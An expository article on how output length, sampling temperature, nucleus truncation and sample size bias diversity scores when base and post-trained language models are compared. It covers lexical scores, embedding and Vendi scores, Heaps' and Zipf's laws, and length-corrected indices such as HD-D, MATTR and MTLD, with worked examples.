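# How output length, temperature and sample size distort diversity comparisons between base and aligned language models

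## What diversity scores measure and what else can move them

Output diversity is the amount of variation among the texts a language model produces. It matters to a writer who asks for ten story ideas and wants ten different ones, and to a program that takes the majority answer from sixteen solutions to a math problem, which gains little if the solutions are nearly identical. Many studies report that models lose diversity when developers train them to act as assistants. These studies compute diversity scores from samples of outputs, and the scores also depend on output length, the settings that control randomness, and the number of outputs sampled.

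### Base models, aligned models and sampling

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Developers then train it further in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses of which a person or another model preferred one. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that pass a check or score well with a model of human preferences. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses "aligned" for models that have gone through such post-training stages and "base" for models that have not. For example, Llama-2-13B is a base model and Llama-2-13B-Chat is its aligned counterpart.

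The word "aligned" can refer to models at different stages of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, through twelve post-trained versions. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, mainly compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after reinforcement learning, so both models were already aligned in Yang's sense. A reported loss of diversity may therefore be measured from the base model or from one that is already partly post-trained.

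Base and aligned models write in the same way, one token at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score u for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop signal. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.

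Nucleus sampling, or top-p, removes unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defined the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. The software discards all other tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. Software usually applies the temperature first, so a lower temperature can shrink the nucleus. With p = 0.8 and the three tokens above, the nucleus at T = 1 holds two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.5 the first token's probability alone exceeds 0.8, so that step has no randomness left.

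Holtzman and colleagues truncated the sampling distribution because text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large became incoherent. They attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have substantial probability. Truncation improves quality by removing variation, some of it worthless, so any score computed on truncated text reflects both the model and the truncation.

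### Variation for one prompt and variation across prompts

Kirk and colleagues separated two things that the word "diversity" can refer to. Let D be any score that takes a set of outputs and returns a number. For each of M prompts the researcher draws K outputs, which form a set Oᵢ. Then:

per-prompt diversity = (1/M) Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

across-prompt diversity = D(the first output from each of the M sets)

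They sampled K = 16 outputs per question to measure per-prompt diversity and one output for each of M = 500 questions to measure across-prompt diversity, all at temperature T = 1. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no per-prompt diversity, though its answers to the 500 questions may vary a great deal. Low across-prompt diversity means that the model uses the same phrases or structure whatever the question. The two scores are not on the same scale, because one comes from sets of 16 outputs and the other from a single set of 500. A 30% fall in per-prompt diversity and a 10% fall in across-prompt diversity therefore need not mean that training narrowed the first three times as much.

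*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts post-training studies by this distinction and by the kind of variation measured. Its table places two findings near each other that can both be true. Kirk and colleagues found a loss of lexical and semantic diversity in summaries. Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that in open-ended code generation, preference-tuned models varied less in words and syntax than base models but had more "effective" semantic diversity, which takes output quality into account, mainly because more of their outputs were valid.

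### The families of scores

The oldest scores count words. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, so a 200-word text with 120 different words scores 0.6. Distinct-n applies the same idea to sequences of n words across a set of outputs:

Distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces a software package for such scores, adds up the ratios for n = 1 to 4. It also proposes a related score that takes little compute, the compression ratio, which is the size of all the outputs joined together divided by their size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. These scores all measure wording, so two outputs that make the same point in different words count as diverse.

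Self-BLEU compares outputs with one another. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. Self-BLEU treats the other outputs as the references and averages:

Self-BLEU = (1/K) Σᵢ BLEU(oᵢ, the other outputs)

Higher values mean less diversity.

Mean pairwise distance usually replaces word overlap with embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. With eᵢ as the embedding of output i, the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

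mean pairwise distance = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Identical outputs score 0 and unrelated ones come near 1. Outputs to one prompt rarely get close to 1, because they share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, a distance of only about 0.3. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. They conclude that homogeneity is comparative, so a distance of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance between responses that express different ideas, given the same prompt and embedding model.

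The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023) took over from the measurement of biodiversity, turns similarities into a count. The researcher fills a K × K matrix S with the similarity of every pair of outputs, computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of S/K, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score equals 1 when all K outputs are identical and K when no two have anything in common. Its advantage over the mean pairwise distance is that it grows in proportion to the number of distinct groups of outputs, whereas the mean distance levels off. If sixteen outputs fall into equal groups, identical within a group and wholly unlike between groups, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8 for two, four and eight groups, while the mean pairwise distance is 0.53, 0.80 and 0.93.

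Entropy needs the model's probabilities and, unlike the other scores, says nothing directly about finished texts. For one next-token distribution,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one token is certain and log m when m tokens are equally likely, so that exp(H) reads as an effective number of options. Yang and colleagues extend this to a whole output Y of L tokens, given a prompt x:

branching factor = exp(H(Y | x) / L)

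A branching factor of 3 means that the model chooses, on average, among the equivalent of three equally likely tokens at each step. Yang and colleagues compute it on the distribution left after nucleus truncation, with p = 0.9 in their main experiments, so this score also depends on a decoding setting.

These families of scores can move in opposite directions on the same outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a story-writing task, a length-adjusted relative of Distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one post-trained line of Olmo 3, while the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as varied wording around increasingly similar content. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes the diversity of a model's token-level predictions from the diversity of its outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based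 fine-tuning affect the two differently.

### How training, length and settings reach the score

Training affects a diversity score by changing both what a model writes and when it stops. Training can make responses longer or shorter. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, note that base models often produce shorter responses than instruction-tuned ones, whereas the style training in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shortened responses by an order of magnitude. Length also varies widely among aligned models. On one news-summarisation task in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, StableLM averaged 133 words and GPT-4 averaged 55. StableLM also had the worst diversity on most of the scores, which the paper says is probably due to length.

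The researcher sets the other factors, which are temperature (T), top-p, the number of samples (K) and the wording of the prompt. K limits how high some scores can go. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model averaged 9.26 groups out of a possible ten, and the aligned model averaged 3.58. Because the base model was so close to the maximum, the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of ten samples.

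A confounder affects the outcome and either affects the supposed cause or varies with it, so its effect gets mixed into the comparison. For example, if a researcher runs the base model at T = 1 and the aligned model at a default of 0.7, nobody can tell from the resulting gap whether temperature or training produced it. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Output length is a mediator when a base model is compared with its own aligned version, because training changes length and length changes the diversity score. Cheng and colleagues and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* both call length a confounder. This looser usage does little harm when the models are unrelated and come from different developers, but for one model before and after training, it suggests that the effect of length should be removed as unrelated to training,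 when training in fact caused it.

Letting each model choose its own output length measures the total effect of training, while fixing the length measures only the part of the effect that does not come through length. The Korean study made both comparisons, though it measured compliance rather than diversity. When it chose its own length, the style-trained model made the disclosures its rules required about 22 percentage points less often than the base model. When the researchers assigned a length, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at the two longer targets and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. The 22-point gap still applies to anyone using the model without an assigned length, but developers can see from the smaller gaps that most of the drop in compliance came with shorter output.

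Length can also be part of the diversity itself. Cheng and colleagues split a model's total uncertainty about its output into two terms:

H(L, Y | x) = H(L | x) + H(Y | L, x)

The first term is uncertainty about the output's length, and the second is uncertainty about its content given that length. Readers would notice if a model sometimes answered in a sentence and sometimes in a page, but a comparison at one fixed length removes this variation.

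### The model's distribution or the system's outputs

Which settings to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to measure how wide the model's own distribution is, the natural reference is T = 1 with no truncation. The trained weights determine that width, so it doesn't change with K, the number of outputs drawn. K matters only as a source of error, because small samples can misstate the width (estimator bias).

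Other studies measure how varied a deployed system's outputs are. In these studies, the recommended temperature, the usual length, the prompt and the handful of outputs a person reads are all part of what is being studied, and standardising them would describe a system that nobody uses. Karouzos and colleagues ran every version of Olmo 3 at T = 0.6 and p = 0.95, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. This gives a clean comparison of the weights under one common setting, but it does not measure the full diversity of the base model's outputs or how the model behaves at the settings its developers recommend.

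Schaeffer and colleagues studied systems, asking fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, fifty times each, for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The effective number of different images was 6.23 when they counted every comparison offered, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded the 132 responses that gave several metaphors. A study of what users see should keep those responses, because they do give the user more variety, but a study of how much responses differ from one another should exclude them, because that variety is all within one response. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised measured diversity by changing only the prompts, whereas a score meant to describe the weights should not change with the prompt.

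A diversity ranking can reverse easily, as an example with two invented models illustrates. Model A picks each word evenly from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and Model B does the same with 500 words. For a given prompt, Model A has five equally likely story ideas. Model B returns one idea 60% of the time and spreads the remaining 40% evenly over forty rarer ones. The figures are averages over many samples.

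| Score | Condition | Model A | Model B | Ranked more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | both write 100 words | 0.95 | 0.91 | A |
| Type-token ratio | A writes 400 words, B writes 100 | 0.82 | 0.91 | B |
| Number of different ideas | K = 5 for both | 3.36 | 2.95 | A |
| Number of different ideas | K = 50 for both | 5.00 | 16.80 | B |

Model A has the larger vocabulary throughout, and its score falls in the second row only because of output length. Model B has the wider distribution of ideas, with an effective number (the exponential of the entropy) of 8.6 against 5 for Model A, but a sample of five outputs wrongly ranks Model A as more diverse. Still, a writer who asks for only five ideas will, on average, get more distinct ones from Model A.

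## Why word-repetition scores fall as text gets longer

Model A's type-token ratio fell in the table above only because its outputs grew longer. Every extra word adds one to the total word count, but it adds to the count of different words only if it has not appeared before. As a text grows, more of the vocabulary has already appeared, so new words become rarer and the ratio falls. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to work on children's speech, where Chotlos described it in 1944.

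### The expected number of different words

Suppose a model draws N words independently, and word w has probability p_w on each draw. The chance that one draw misses w is 1 − p_w, so the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − p_w)^N. The word therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_w)^N. Adding these probabilities over the whole vocabulary gives the expected number of different words:

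E[V(N)] = Σ_w [1 − (1 − p_w)^N]

The expected type-token ratio is E[V(N)]/N, where E[V(N)] is the expected number of distinct words in N draws. E[V(N)] grows more slowly than N because each distinct word counts only once. After N draws, the chance that the next word is new is Σ_w p_w (1 − p_w)^N, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every draw.

With 1,000 equally likely words, the expected number of different words in a text of N words is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N). That is 95 in a text of 100 words, 330 in a text of 400 and 632 in a text of 1,000, so the ratio of different words to total words falls from 0.95 to 0.82 to 0.63. After 1,000 words, the next word is new only 37% of the time. After 10,000, nearly the whole vocabulary has appeared and the ratio is 0.10. For any finite vocabulary the ratio keeps falling towards zero, so collecting more text does not make it settle at a value that describes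 the model.

### How real word frequencies change the curve

In real text, some words are much more common than others. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 equally likely words and for 1,000 words that follow Zipf's law exactly.

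| Words in the text | Type-token ratio, equally likely words | Type-token ratio, Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Under Zipf's law, common words start repeating almost at once, while rare ones take a long time to appear. The ratio is therefore lower at every length in the table than when all words are equally likely. It also falls faster, dropping by nearly half between 100 and 1,000 words instead of by a third.

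Heaps' law describes the same slowdown in real text. It relates the number of different words V to the text length L through a power:

V = αL^β, so that type-token ratio = V/L = αL^(β − 1)

Here α is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. In *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024) fitted the law to six collections of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish. Each collection had more than a billion words, and the values of β ranged from 0.53 to 0.61. At those values, doubling the length of a text lowers its type-token ratio by 24 to 28%. Their collection of English books has 2.62 billion words and a ratio of 0.0012, which is almost useless for judging how varied the books are.

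Heaps' law fits large collections better than it fits a single text. Font-Clos and Corral (2014) showed in *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* that vocabulary within one text does not grow as a fixed power of length, because the effective exponent falls as the text gets longer. Doubling the length of a paragraph should therefore lower its type-token ratio by less than the exponents from billion-word collections imply. In the Zipf example above, vocabulary grows with an effective exponent of about 0.72 between 100 and 1,000 words.

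The derivation can work well for real books even though writers do not draw words independently. A book about whales uses "whale" in clusters. Font-Clos and Corral reasoned that a word occurring n times in a book of L words is absent from a stretch of ℓ words with probability of about (1 − ℓ/L)^n, as if someone had shuffled the book. Their curves closely matched 28 books of about 28,000 to 147,000 words. Clustering has little effect on the curves because only a word's first appearance adds to the vocabulary, and first appearances fall almost at random even when later ones cluster. Font-Clos and Corral chose books whose word frequencies fit Zipf's law well, so a short chatbot answer may follow the curve less closely.

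The curve also differs between models. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) compared abstracts from the medical database PubMed with imitations generated by GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. β was above 0.70 in every generated collection, higher than is typical of human writing, and vocabulary grew more slowly as the models got larger. At a β of 0.70, doubling the length lowers the ratio by 19%. Because β varies between models, a correction that assumes one exponent for all of them will overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

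### Word sequences and compression

The derivation also applies to Distinct-n if the sum runs over sequences of n words instead of single words, but only approximately, because neighbouring sequences overlap and so are not independent. There are far more possible sequences than words, so sequences repeat less and the ratio falls more slowly. A vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely words allows a million different pairs, and a 1,000-word text would score above 0.999 on Distinct-2. Real text scores lower because pairs such as "of the" keep recurring. N-gram diversity, the sum of these ratios for different values of n, therefore also falls with length, and most of the fall probably comes from the shorter sequences.

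For each text length, Liu and colleagues built sets of 2,000 sentences, drawing some from an artificial word distribution and others from film subtitles. Distinct fell sharply with length in both. The artificial distribution was the same at every length, so length alone must have caused the fall there. Small differences in length can matter too. Two dialogue systems in their comparison tied on Distinct at 2.35, although one system's replies averaged 9.93 in length and the other's 8.67. Human raters gave the system with longer replies a slightly higher diversity score, 5.35 against 5.08. To correct for length, Liu and colleagues propose Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, which divides by an expected number of different words instead of the total number of words.

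The compression ratio rises with length, which again means lower measured diversity. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. The start of a text has little before it to repeat, so a larger share of the text can be replaced as it grows. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, a little over 5,000 English words, so the ratio should level off once the text is much longer than that.

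### Joining several outputs into one text

Researchers who measure diversity across several outputs often pool all the words before computing a ratio. N in the formula is then the number of outputs multiplied by their length. The table shows the expected type-token ratio for the source with 1,000 equally likely words.

| Outputs joined (K) | 100 words each | 400 words each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
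| 4 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Four pooled 100-word outputs score the same as one 400-word output, because the total word count is the same. Drawing sixteen short outputs instead of one lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50, although the model has not changed. Real outputs to one prompt also share names and topic words, which lowers the score further. Researchers want to detect this lack of diversity, but a single score doesn't separate it from the effect of having more words.

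Pool sizes vary between studies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) pools the word sequences of ten outputs per prompt, Karouzos and colleagues pool sixteen, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* joins a model's outputs for all the prompts in a dataset. Raw ratios from pools of different sizes would not be comparable, even for outputs of equal length.

Computing the ratio for each output and averaging the results removes the dependence on K, but the score then measures only repetition within each output. A model that returned the same text sixteen times would get the same score as one that returned sixteen different texts with equally varied wording.

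### Six models summarising the same news

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested how much length affects these scores in practice. It took 500 random articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, and compared summaries from six instruction-tuned models with three human-written texts for each article: the article itself, its first three sentences and a reference summary. Because the scores compare summaries of different articles, they measure across-prompt diversity. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show how post-training affects the scores.

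The table gives some of the results for CNN/DailyMail. Self-repetition measures how often four-word sequences in one summary occur in the others. ROUGE-L overlap is the average similarity between pairs of summaries, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Higher n-gram diversity scores mean more diverse summaries, while higher values on the other three scores mean less diverse ones.

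| Text | Average words | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | ROUGE-L overlap | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 452 | 2.637 | 6.216 | 0.118 | 0.003 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 3.041 | 4.276 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Reference summary | 52 | 3.164 | 3.842 | 0.074 | 0 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.673 | 4.940 | 0.126 | 0.002 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.926 | 4.688 | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.874 | 4.159 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
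| StableBeluga | 91 | 3.028 | 4.467 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.939 | 3.608 | 0.084 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 3.124 | 3.909 | 0.098 | 0.001 |

The human-written text shows the effect most clearly. The first three sentences of the journalists' articles score 3.041 on n-gram diversity, while the full articles score 2.637. By this score alone, the full articles are less diverse than the summaries from any of the six models.

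*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports that all scores in the type-token ratio family correlate strongly with length, scores that compare pairs of texts correlate moderately, and Self-BLEU correlates only weakly. Pairwise scores avoid the joined-text effect because they never join the texts, but two long texts still have more chances to share words than two short ones. The Self-BLEU result needs caution because seven of its nine values in the table are 0.003 or lower, which leaves little variation to correlate with length. The values are this low because summaries of unrelated articles share few word sequences. Outputs to the same prompt share much more wording, so Self-BLEU might depend more on length for them.

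To control for length, the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest one from any source for the same article. The next table gives the compression ratios before and after the cut.

| Text | CNN/DailyMail, full | CNN/DailyMail, cut | XSUM, full | XSUM, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 2.615 | 2.268 | 2.511 | 2.162 |
| First three sentences | 2.369 | 2.274 | 2.316 | 2.179 |
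| Reference summary | 2.277 | 2.189 | 2.276 | 2.230 |
| StableLM | 2.724 | 2.393 | 2.745 | 2.342 |
| Mistral | 2.499 | 2.320 | 2.531 | 2.308 |
| Llama-2 | 2.543 | 2.960 | 2.634 | 2.345 |
| StableBeluga | 2.452 | 2.288 | 2.461 | 2.210 |
| FlanT5 | 2.453 | 2.288 | 2.666 | 2.490 |
| GPT-4 | 2.361 | 2.287 | 2.394 | 2.213 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the full articles had the second-worst ratio of the nine sources before the cut and the second-best after it. All three human texts then scored as more diverse than all six models, though the articles beat GPT-4 by only 0.019. On XSUM, GPT-4 and StableBeluga scored as slightly more diverse than the human reference summaries even after the cut. The gap between StableLM and GPT-4 shrank by roughly two-thirds, from 0.363 to 0.106 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.351 to 0.129 on XSUM.

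Some of that narrowing may occur because the cut texts are too short to contain much repetition. For the invented Models A and B, the gap in type-token ratio is about three times as wide when both texts are 400 words long as when both are 100. Cutting texts to a short common length therefore removes length bias but also makes a real difference harder to detect.

Llama-2's ratio on CNN/DailyMail rose from 2.543 to 2.960 after truncation. Truncation keeps only the openings, so a model that begins many summaries with the same phrase could score worse on the truncated texts. But Llama-2's ratio fell on XSUM, so this explanation would have to apply only to CNN/DailyMail.

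The study also applied length control to five datasets of instructions for training assistants. This time the researchers cut every dataset to the same number of instructions as well as the same length, which controls both causes of the joined-text effect. Before the adjustment, Dolly had the best compression ratio (2.578) and Open Assistant ranked third (2.886). Afterwards, Open Assistant ranked first (2.370) and Dolly third (2.832).

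*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calls truncation impractical for published research and leaderboards. Truncation cuts every text to a length set by the shortest one, so adding a model that writes shorter summaries would mean recalculating the scores of all the others. That is sometimes impossible because the earlier outputs are no longer available. Truncation also discards any repetition near the end of longer texts. The paper recommends reporting length alongside every score and says that scores cannot be meaningfully compared when lengths differ.

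### When aligned outputs are longer or shorter than base outputs

If post-training makes outputs longer, word-repetition scores fall even when the model's choice of words stays the same, so the measured loss of diversity is too large. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often makes outputs longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

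*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports that, on short questions about controversial topics, the average output length was 37 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and 412 for its Chat version. On a second set of open-ended questions, it was 149 and 552. A source that drew words from the Zipf distribution above would have a type-token ratio of 0.75 at 37 words and 0.45 at 412, so comparing single answers could show a large loss of diversity where none had occurred.

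Lake and colleagues measured diversity without joining the outputs, using the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common. On the controversial questions, this overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest overlap, 0.45, but its average length was only 98, so greater length cannot be the only reason aligned answers resemble one another.

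Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is often much longer than the answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed it before computing any score. If they had left it in, the aligned reasoning models would have had far more text than the base model, and any ratio not corrected for length would have fallen.

When post-training shortens outputs, the bias runs the other way. The aligned model's score rises because it writes less, which can hide a real loss of diversity or make it look like a gain. The style training in the Korean study described earlier would have this effect. If the aligned model writes shorter outputs and still scores as more repetitive, length cannot explain the gap. FlanT5's XSUM summaries are an example, although the comparison is with other aligned models. They averaged 21 words, by far the shortest of the six models, yet their n-gram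 diversity was the second lowest at 2.743. Human reference summaries of the same average length scored 3.211.

A preference for short text can also enter through training. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) studied methods that train a model to prefer the more diverse of two responses. They applied one such method, Diverse Preference Optimization, to pairs of short stories ranked by an entropy score, which also tends to be higher for shorter text. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When they kept only pairs within five words of each other in length, the average difference fell to about one word. Without that limit, the method could raise the score partly by teaching the model to write shorter text.

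## Lexical diversity indices that correct for length

Linguists have proposed many replacements for the type-token ratio that are meant to correct for length, and researchers now apply several of them to generated text. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that imitate human users, includes three in its scores. *GenTREC* (2025) used three, along with the plain ratio, to compare machine-written documents with human ones, and the human documents were more diverse on all four measures.

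In *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, Bestgen (2024) ran the main indices on the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The passage has 165 words, 100 of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.606.

### Rescaling the counts

The simplest corrections keep the two counts and change the arithmetic. With V different words and N words in total:

root TTR = V / √N

Herdan's C = log V / log N

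Maas a² = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

For the Alice passage these give 7.79, 0.902 and 0.0442 with logarithms to base 10. A higher Maas value means less diversity.

Each formula is constant only if vocabulary grows in a particular way. Root TTR is constant if V grows with the square root of N, which is Heaps' law with β = 0.5. Herdan's C is constant if V equals N raised to a fixed power, which is Heaps' law with α = 1. The next table shows all three for the source from the previous section that draws from 1,000 words following Zipf's law.

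| Words in the text | Type-token ratio | Root TTR | Herdan's C | Maas a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 9.0 | 0.87 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 10.6 | 0.84 | 0.053 |

Root TTR overcorrects here, so longer texts look more diverse. Herdan's C still falls as texts get longer. Maas barely changes, but that depends on the word frequencies. With a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely words, it rises from 0.005 for a 100-word text to 0.022 for a 1,000-word text. A base model and its aligned version may differ in how their vocabulary grows with text length, and then the same formula would correct one better than the other.

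The reported Maas value also depends on the software. For the Alice passage, the program TAALED gives 0.0442 and koRpus gives 0.1386. Bestgen explains that TAALED reports a² and koRpus reports a. The koRpus figure also matches natural logarithms rather than base 10. Maas values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version of the formula.

### Sampling a fixed number of words: vocd-D and HD-D

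Another approach estimates how many different words a text would contain if it were shorter. The researcher picks a sample size n and finds the average number of different words in random samples of n words from the text.

The program vocd does this by drawing random samples of several sizes, usually 35 to 50 words. It then looks for the value of D that makes the following curve fit the average ratios best:

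type-token ratio = (D / N) × [√(1 + 2N / D) − 1]

Here N is the sample size, and a higher D means a more diverse text. Bestgen credits a 2007 study by McCarthy and Jarvis with showing that the random draws only approximate something that a formula gives exactly. The exact version is HD-D, named after the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a word occurs f times in a text of N words, a sample of n words contains it at least once with probability

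1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. HD-D adds these probabilities over all the different words and divides by n. The usual n is 42, the middle of vocd's range of sample sizes. This is the full calculation for the Alice passage:

| Occurrences in the passage | Number of such words | Chance of appearing in a 42-word sample | Expected different words |
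|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.255 | 18.07 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.445 | 6.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.588 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.695 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.775 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.834 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.934 | 0.93 |
| All | 100 | | 34.77 |

Samples of 42 words contain 34.77 different words on average, so HD-D is 34.77 / 42 = 0.828. On vocd's curve, that ratio at 42 words corresponds to a D of about 84.

HD-D removes the length effect because, if a source draws its words independently, 42 words picked at random from its output are themselves 42 independent draws, however long the output is. The expected HD-D is therefore the expected type-token ratio of a 42-word text, which can be calculated with the vocabulary formula in the previous section. For the Zipf source, it is 0.74 at output lengths of 100, 400 and 1,000 words.

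### Averaging over a moving window: MATTR

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) also reduces every text to a fixed length, but it uses stretches of consecutive words. The researcher computes the ratio for words 1 to n, then for words 2 to n + 1, and so on to the end, and averages the results:

MATTR = [1 / (N − n + 1)] Σᵢ (Vᵢ / n)

Vᵢ is the number of different words in window i, and n is usually 50. The first window of the Alice passage has 38 different words, a ratio of 0.76. Moving the window one word along drops "Alice" and adds "book", which the window already contains, so the count falls to 37. The next move drops "was", which occurs again later in the window, and adds "thought", so the count returns to 38. The average ratio over all 116 windows is 0.799.

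MATTR is unaffected by any repetition more than n words apart. If the conclusion of an essay repeats its introduction, HD-D falls but MATTR does not change. Which is better depends on whether the researcher cares about local repetition or the text as a whole.

MATTR also gives words in the middle of a text more weight than words near the ends. In the Alice passage, the first word is in one window and the 60th is in fifty. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) isolates the effect with artificial texts. One 200-word text contains 48 words that occur once and one word that occurs 152 times. With a window of 50, MATTR is 0.338 when the 48 rare words are in the middle, 0.176 when they are all at one end, and 0.10 when half are at each end. HD-D is the same for all three arrangements.

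Real texts are less extreme, but Bestgen checked 180 texts by learners of Italian and found that words occurring only once were unevenly spread, with more near the ends in some texts and more in the middle in others. The effect should be strongest in short texts. In a 100-word chatbot answer, only the 50th and 51st words get full weight, so a formulaic opening or closing line counts for less than the same words in the middle.

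### Measuring how long a text lasts before it repeats: MTLD

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) fixes the level of repetition and measures the length needed to reach it. *Add-One-In* (2025), which concerns the selection of examples for language models, gives the formula as:

MTLD = total words / number of factors

A factor is a stretch of text whose type-token ratio has just fallen below a threshold, usually 0.72. The program starts with the first ten words, adds one word at a time until the ratio falls below the threshold, and then begins a new factor. Leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a factor, according to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards the threshold. The program then repeats the procedure from the last word to the first and averages the two results.

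Read forwards, the Alice passage completes its first factor after 56 words, 40 of them different, because 40 / 56 = 0.714, which is below the 0.72 threshold. The second factor takes another 95 words. The remaining 14 words include 13 different ones, a ratio of 0.929, so they count as (1 − 0.929) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.255 of a factor. The forward result is therefore 165 / 2.255 = 73.2. Read backwards, the factors take 103 and 49 words. The remaining 13 words are all different and count as zero, so the backward result is 165 / 2 = 82.5. The average of the two results is 77.8.

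The nine-word gap between the two directions comes partly from the leftover words, which matter most when a text is short or very diverse and so contains few complete factors. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of speech by 20 intermediate learners of English, in which MTLD depended less on length than the type-token ratio and root TTR did if the texts had at least 100 words. Many base-model outputs are shorter than that, as in the Llama 2 example above.

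### Dividing by an expected count: EAD

Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), the correction by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, needs an expected number of different words for its denominator. An exact value would require the probability that each word never appears anywhere in the outputs, which is hard to compute. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a source that picks every word in the vocabulary with equal probability:

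EAD = V / (S × [1 − ((S − 1) / S)^N])

V is again the number of different words, N is the total number of words, and S is the size of the vocabulary. The recommended value of S is 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT.

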